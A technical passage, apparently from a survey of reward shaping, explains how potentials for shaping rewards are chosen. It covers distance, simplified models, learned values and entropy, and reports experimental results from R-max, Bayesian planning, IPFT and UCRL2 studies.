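Learned rewards can also help agents that don't search a tree. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that starts with a random policy on a chain of states and receives a reward only at the end. Without shaping, the agent learns the right action in one more state from each successful run, working back from the end, so it needs as many successes as there are states. If it also learns a shaping reward from its successes, it has the optimal policy after the first success, because the learned reward marks the best action in each state without lookahead.

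## How are potentials chosen, and how much do they help planners?

An exact planner with V* as its potential would need to look only one step ahead, but designers rarely know V*. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with language models that carry out tasks on websites, makes this point about large environments in general and observes that many methods instead use learned value estimates and give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the best. A designer can also build a potential from the distance to a goal, the solution to an easier task, or a measure of how certain the agent is about its situation.

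### Distance to the goal

If a task has a goal, the simplest guess is that nearer states are better. Grzes and Kudenko used the following potential for R-max in a maze, following Asmuth and colleagues:

Φ(s) = r_g + r_s d(s)/ρ

Here r_g is the reward for reaching the goal, r_s is the reward for each step (zero or negative), d(s) is the straight-line distance to the goal, and ρ is the probability that a move succeeds. In the maze, r_g was 1, r_s was −0.01 and ρ was 0.8. A move that works 80% of the time takes 1.25 attempts on average, so a cell ten squares from the goal has a potential of 1 − 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.875.

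The formula assumes that the agent can walk straight to the goal. Walls make the real route longer, so the potential tends to be too high. This suits R-max, but it can trap a planner that searches to a fixed depth H. Suppose the agent stands two squares from the goal on the wrong side of a wall, and the way round takes 20 steps. With γ = 1, all plans that don't reach the goal within H steps collect the same reward, so the planner picks whichever one ends closest to the goal in a straight line. It stays beside the wall unless its search reaches a closer cell, which may require looking ahead most of the way round.

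A goal can also be a list of conditions instead of a place. Saborío and Hertzberg's *Towards Domain-independent Biases for Action Selection in Robotic Task-planning under Uncertainty* (2018) derives the bonus almost entirely from a clear statement of the goal and uses it in Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT. *Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) describes the idea as partial goal satisfaction. Such a potential can mislead the planner when the agent has to undo one part of the goal to achieve another. For example, if a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and leave the door closed, closing the door first raises the potential, but the robot then has to open the door to put the cup away, which lowers the potential again.

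Sometimes the agent doesn't know where the goal is. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies an agent that has to find the source of a smell, so its potential depends on its belief about the source's position. The potential encourages movement towards the source, because the true value function should have a similar shape, and is used to speed up value iteration. By the rule for final values derived earlier, shaped value iteration from zeros matches ordinary value iteration from Φ, so fewer sweeps are needed when Φ is close to the true value function.

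### Solving an easier version of the task

Grzes and Kudenko also had a program, rather than a designer, produce a potential. The program solves a version of the task in which no move is blocked and every action has its most likely effect, which they call the free space assumption. In a maze, this assumption removes the walls and the slips. That normally gives every state a value at least as high as its true value, so the potential is admissible.

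This reasoning may not hold outside mazes. Suppose an action usually leads to a worthless state, but has a 0.2 probability of leading to a state worth 100 that no other action can reach. Without discounting, the action is worth 20. The free space model predicts only the worthless state, which it values at 0, so the potential may be too low. This isn't a problem in a maze, because the agent can generally choose another move to reach the cell it might slip into.

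The full algorithm improves the simplified model while R-max runs. It starts with one imaginary observation of each action's expected effect, then adds the real observations. A few unlucky observations could push the potential below V*, so the algorithm makes a correction once R-max has gone 100 episodes without replanning. For every action that the agent has tried fewer than m times, it adds enough imaginary successes to bring the count up to m. If the potential was too low, the agent then explores further.

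The maze experiment compared four versions of R-max over 30 runs of 1,500 episodes, with m = 5 and γ = 1. Plain R-max collected the least reward. The straight-line potential helped considerably, and the fixed free-space potential did equally well from about episode 50. The version that kept improving its model did best. All four eventually earned reward at the same rate, so shaping sped up learning but didn't improve the final policy.

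The two fixed potentials have similar values, which makes their similar results plausible. For a cell ten squares directly left of the goal, the distance formula gives 0.875 and the free-space model gives 0.9. For a cell ten squares left and ten up, they give about 0.82 and 0.8. The distance formula accounts for slips but allows diagonal shortcuts, while the free-space model ignores slips but rules out diagonal shortcuts. The comparison covers only one maze, and the agent knew the rewards in advance, so it doesn't show how much a computed potential would save in other tasks.

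Kim and colleagues simplified a harder problem. Their agent holds a belief about the transition probabilities and updates it after every move. An ideal plan would allow for everything the agent might learn later, but computing one is intractable except in special cases. Their two potentials come from ordinary Markov decision processes in which the agent has nothing left to learn:

- **Sampled models.** The program draws 10 models from the belief, solves each one, and averages their optimal values, weighted by each model's probability given the data.
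- **Optimistic model.** The program takes the average model, adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) for an action tried n times, and solves the result.

The first potential can overrate states where the agent lacks information. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and opening the wrong door ends the task. In each sampled model the agent knows which door to open, so the potential is 10. The real agent has to guess, so the state's true value is only 5.

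Kim and colleagues tested both potentials on five tasks, with γ = 0.95 and 0.1 seconds of computing time per move. The table gives the average total reward when the agent started with a flat prior belief. BOP is a similar search with much cruder bounds on leaf values, and BAMCP is a Monte Carlo tree search.

| Method | Chain, 5 states | Double loop, 9 states | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze, 264 states |
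|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model | 2,556 | 300 | 71.9 | 28.2 | 937 |
| Sampled models | 2,584 | 305 | 71.3 | 24.5 | 786 |
| Same search without shaping | 2,516 | 297 | 69.8 | 21.4 | 772 |
| BOP | 2,541 | 286 | 54.7 | 9.0 | 139 |
| BAMCP | 1,850 | 387 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 134 |

Compared with the same search without shaping, which is the fairest baseline, the optimistic potential gained 32% on the larger grid and 21% in the maze, but almost nothing on the chain, where a small search tree was enough. Most of the lead over BOP in the maze came from the better bounds, which alone raised the total from 139 to 772. With a prior belief better suited to these tasks, the gains from shaping fell to 7% on the larger grid and 2% in the maze. The results also use the best of six values for β, which favours the optimistic potential.

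These gains come from searching in better places, since shaping doesn't change which action this planner picks from a given tree. The experiment therefore doesn't test how much a potential helps by correcting leaf scores.

BAMCP won clearly on the double loop. Kim and colleagues suspect that tuning its exploration constant let BAMCP override the prior belief, and they saw similar behaviour in a test with two slot machines. With a misleading prior, BAMCP sometimes beat the policy that was optimal for that prior.

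### Values learned from experience

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a learned leaf evaluation. When its search reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the result of the game as a number v from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The program averages these estimates into the values of the moves that led to the position. Training moves v closer to the results of the program's games against itself.

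The network therefore has the same role as Shannon's count of pieces. By the equivalence, v is also a potential if the earlier conditions on end states and untried moves hold. Training changes v, but v stays fixed during a single search, so the potentials still cancel.

A learned value function depends on the positions it was trained on. As in sparse sampling, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and this overestimate grows with the number of leaves. Suppose ten leaves are all worth 0.5, and the network's error on each is equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. The highest score is then too high by 0.08 on average, rising to nearly 0.1 with 100 leaves. AlphaZero reduces this effect by averaging leaf values, so that no single leaf decides the value of a move.

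*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), cited earlier for its bound on planning errors, found that learned values were persistently overestimated in agents that use them with short look-ahead to control simulated robots. The planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, but the value function evaluates a separate learned policy, which may choose actions that the data don't cover. The paper attributes the overestimates to this mismatch and proposes keeping the policy closer to the planner's behaviour.

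Agents without a model can also learn a potential from experience. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, had an agent learn two value functions at once, a detailed one and a coarse one that grouped neighbouring states. The agent learned the coarse one faster because each experience updated the value of a whole group, and it used those estimates as the potential for learning the detailed one. This works if the states in a group have similar values. A group that covers both sides of a wall gives both sides the same potential, even if only one leads to the goal.

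Their test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. The car received a reward of 1 for reaching the right hilltop and −1 for the left one. With 231 detailed states, the shaped learner collected a total reward of about 2,500 in 10,000 episodes, and the unshaped learner collected 1,500. On larger versions, when the unshaped learner reached 1,500, the shaped learner had about 4,500 with 1,600 states and about 7,200 with 10,000 states. These are averages over 10 runs.

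The results measure how much faster an agent learns when it never looks ahead, so they aren't evidence about planners. The shaping was also not exactly potential-based during learning, because the program updated a group's value just before the agent left it. The potential subtracted on departure therefore differed slightly from the one added on arrival, but this difference disappears as the coarse values settle.

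### Rewarding certainty

When an agent can't observe its state directly, a potential can reward it for finding out more, but an average of state potentials over the agent's belief does not. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses such an average for tasks with several stages, where unreliable observations leave the agent unsure which stage it has reached. If the last stage has a potential of 1 and the others 0, and the probability of being in the last stage rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the bonus at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43.

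Averaging the potentials of the states the agent might be in rewards apparent progress but not gathering information. Suppose two states are equally likely and have potentials of 10 and 0, so the average is 5. A perfect test will show the agent which state it is in, so the potential will become 10 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 5. Without discounting, the test therefore has an expected bonus of 0.

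A certainty potential instead rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty, as measured by entropy. Entropy is about 0.69 when two states are equally likely and 0 when the agent knows its state. If the potential is minus the entropy, the test earns a bonus of 0.69, whatever the result. Fischer and Taş give a reason to expect such a potential to resemble V*. Information allows better decisions, so V* is typically higher at beliefs where the agent is certain. However, entropy doesn't distinguish good news from bad, and the potential also rewards learning facts irrelevant to the task.

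Eck and colleagues compared three potentials in 2013 on RockSample, a task in which an agent moves around a grid with rocks of unknown quality. The agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. The first potential rewarded certainty about the rocks, the second rewarded being close to a rock of uncertain quality, and the third, called NoExit, discouraged the agent from leaving until it was certain about every rock.

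At the shortest planning depths, all three potentials earned more of the original reward than planning without shaping, and none did significantly worse at any depth. NoExit did much better than the others because it addressed a specific mistake. A planner with a short horizon leaves too early because its search reaches the certain 10 points for leaving but not the larger total available from sampling more rocks first. The designers had to know about this mistake to write NoExit, so its result shows how much a potential aimed at a known problem can help, while the certainty potential is a better guide to what a general-purpose measure can do.

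Eck and colleagues extended this work to a range of standard problems in 2016. Fischer and Taş count four types of belief-based potential in the 2016 work, and they applied the idea to tasks with continuous positions. Their planner, the Information Particle Filter Tree (IPFT), represents a belief by a small set of possible states and estimates the belief's entropy from them. It adds a bonus for reduced entropy, multiplied by a weight λ, to the rewards in a Monte Carlo tree search called PFT-DPW.

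The main test is Light Dark, where an agent on a line has to stop at position 0. The reward is 100 for stopping there, −100 for stopping anywhere else, and −1 for each move. The agent's observations of its position get noisier the further it is from a light at position 10. The agent often does best by going to the light first, even if this takes it away from the goal, and then going to the goal. In a harder version, the moves are also inexact and the observations noisier. In Laser Tag, the agent has to find and tag a moving target.

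The table shows the average original reward over 1,000 simulations, with γ = 0.95 and up to one second of planning per step. POMCPOW is another tree search for such tasks.

| Planner | Light Dark, steps up to 10 | Light Dark, steps up to 3 | Harder version, steps up to 10 | Harder version, steps up to 3 | Laser Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPFT, bonus with discount | 55.4 | 27.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | −8.9 |
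| IPFT, bonus without discount | 58.2 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 35.9 | −9.0 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.4 | 33.9 | −33.1 | −19.6 | −12.0 |
| POMCPOW | 58.6 | −2.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 | −9.9 |

The bonus made the largest difference in the harder version, where PFT-DPW lost points on average. It made little difference in the easier version with long steps, which PFT-DPW already handled well. With short steps, the discounted bonus lowered the average from 33.9 to 27.8 (each with a standard error of 0.8), so a certainty potential can also hurt a planner. The gain was smaller in Laser Tag because searching for the target already provides information.

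The weight λ matters because entropy and reward have different units. As λ approaches 0, IPFT behaves like PFT-DPW. If λ is too large, the planner gathers information even when doing so reduces its reward. In the harder version with short steps, the results changed little for weights between 60 and 120, but that range depends on the size of the task's rewards.

### A ceiling for optimistic learners

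Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, asked how much shaping can improve a guarantee for agents that learn a model. They use undiscounted tasks that never end, and judge an agent by its regret. If ρ* is the best possible average reward per step, the regret after T steps is

Tρ* − total reward collected.

An agent that collects 850 points in 1,000 steps when ρ* = 0.9 has a regret of 50.

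The example algorithm is UCRL2. Like R-max, it is optimistic: it plans with the most favourable model that is statistically compatible with its data. The guarantee depends on the maximum expected hitting cost, κ. Let r_max be the highest possible reward per step, and let the shortfall at each step be r_max minus the reward received. The cost of going from s to s′ is the expected total shortfall on the way, under the policy that minimises it. κ is the largest such cost between any two states.

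From a poor state, the agent can always travel to a better one and lose at most κ on the way. The optimistic values of any two states therefore differ by at most κ, which limits the harm from a wrong prediction about the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 max(1, κ) |S| √(|A| T log(T/δ)).

Dai and Walter proved that shaping can at most halve or double κ. The undiscounted bonus lowers the cost of going from s to s′ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and raises the cost of returning by the same amount, so the cost of the round trip stays the same. For the two states with the most expensive trip between them, the round trip costs at least κ, so one direction must still cost at least κ/2 after shaping. A potential of −Φ undoes the shaping, so the same argument shows that shaping can't more than double κ. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates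 the theorem and also bases it on the constant total around a loop.

For example, suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step in one room and 0.9 in another, with r_max = 1. Each attempt to change rooms succeeds half the time, so changing rooms takes two steps on average. Going to the better room costs 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and returning costs 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A potential of 0.8 in the better room makes both trips cost 1, so κ falls from 1.8 to 1. In Dai and Walter's own example, the rewards are 0.89 and 0.9, and each attempt succeeds one time in 20. The trips cost 2.2 and 2.0, so the best potential lowers κ only from 2.2 to 2.1.

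The theorem requires κ to be finite, ρ* to be below r_max, and the shaped rewards to stay between 0 and r_max. Dai and Walter acknowledge that a designer who picks a potential without knowing the task may violate the last condition.

The factor-of-two ceiling applies to an upper limit on regret, so the actual regret may change by more or less than that. Dai and Walter add that shaping may have a greater effect in discounted tasks or on other algorithms, such as SARSA, which Grześ and Kudenko shaped in Mountain Car. The ceiling also doesn't cover planners with a short horizon, because UCRL2 plans far enough ahead to find a nearly optimal policy for its model. In the four-state task, shaping with V* raises a one-step planner's return from 1 to 9, and the improvement would grow with a larger reward in B.
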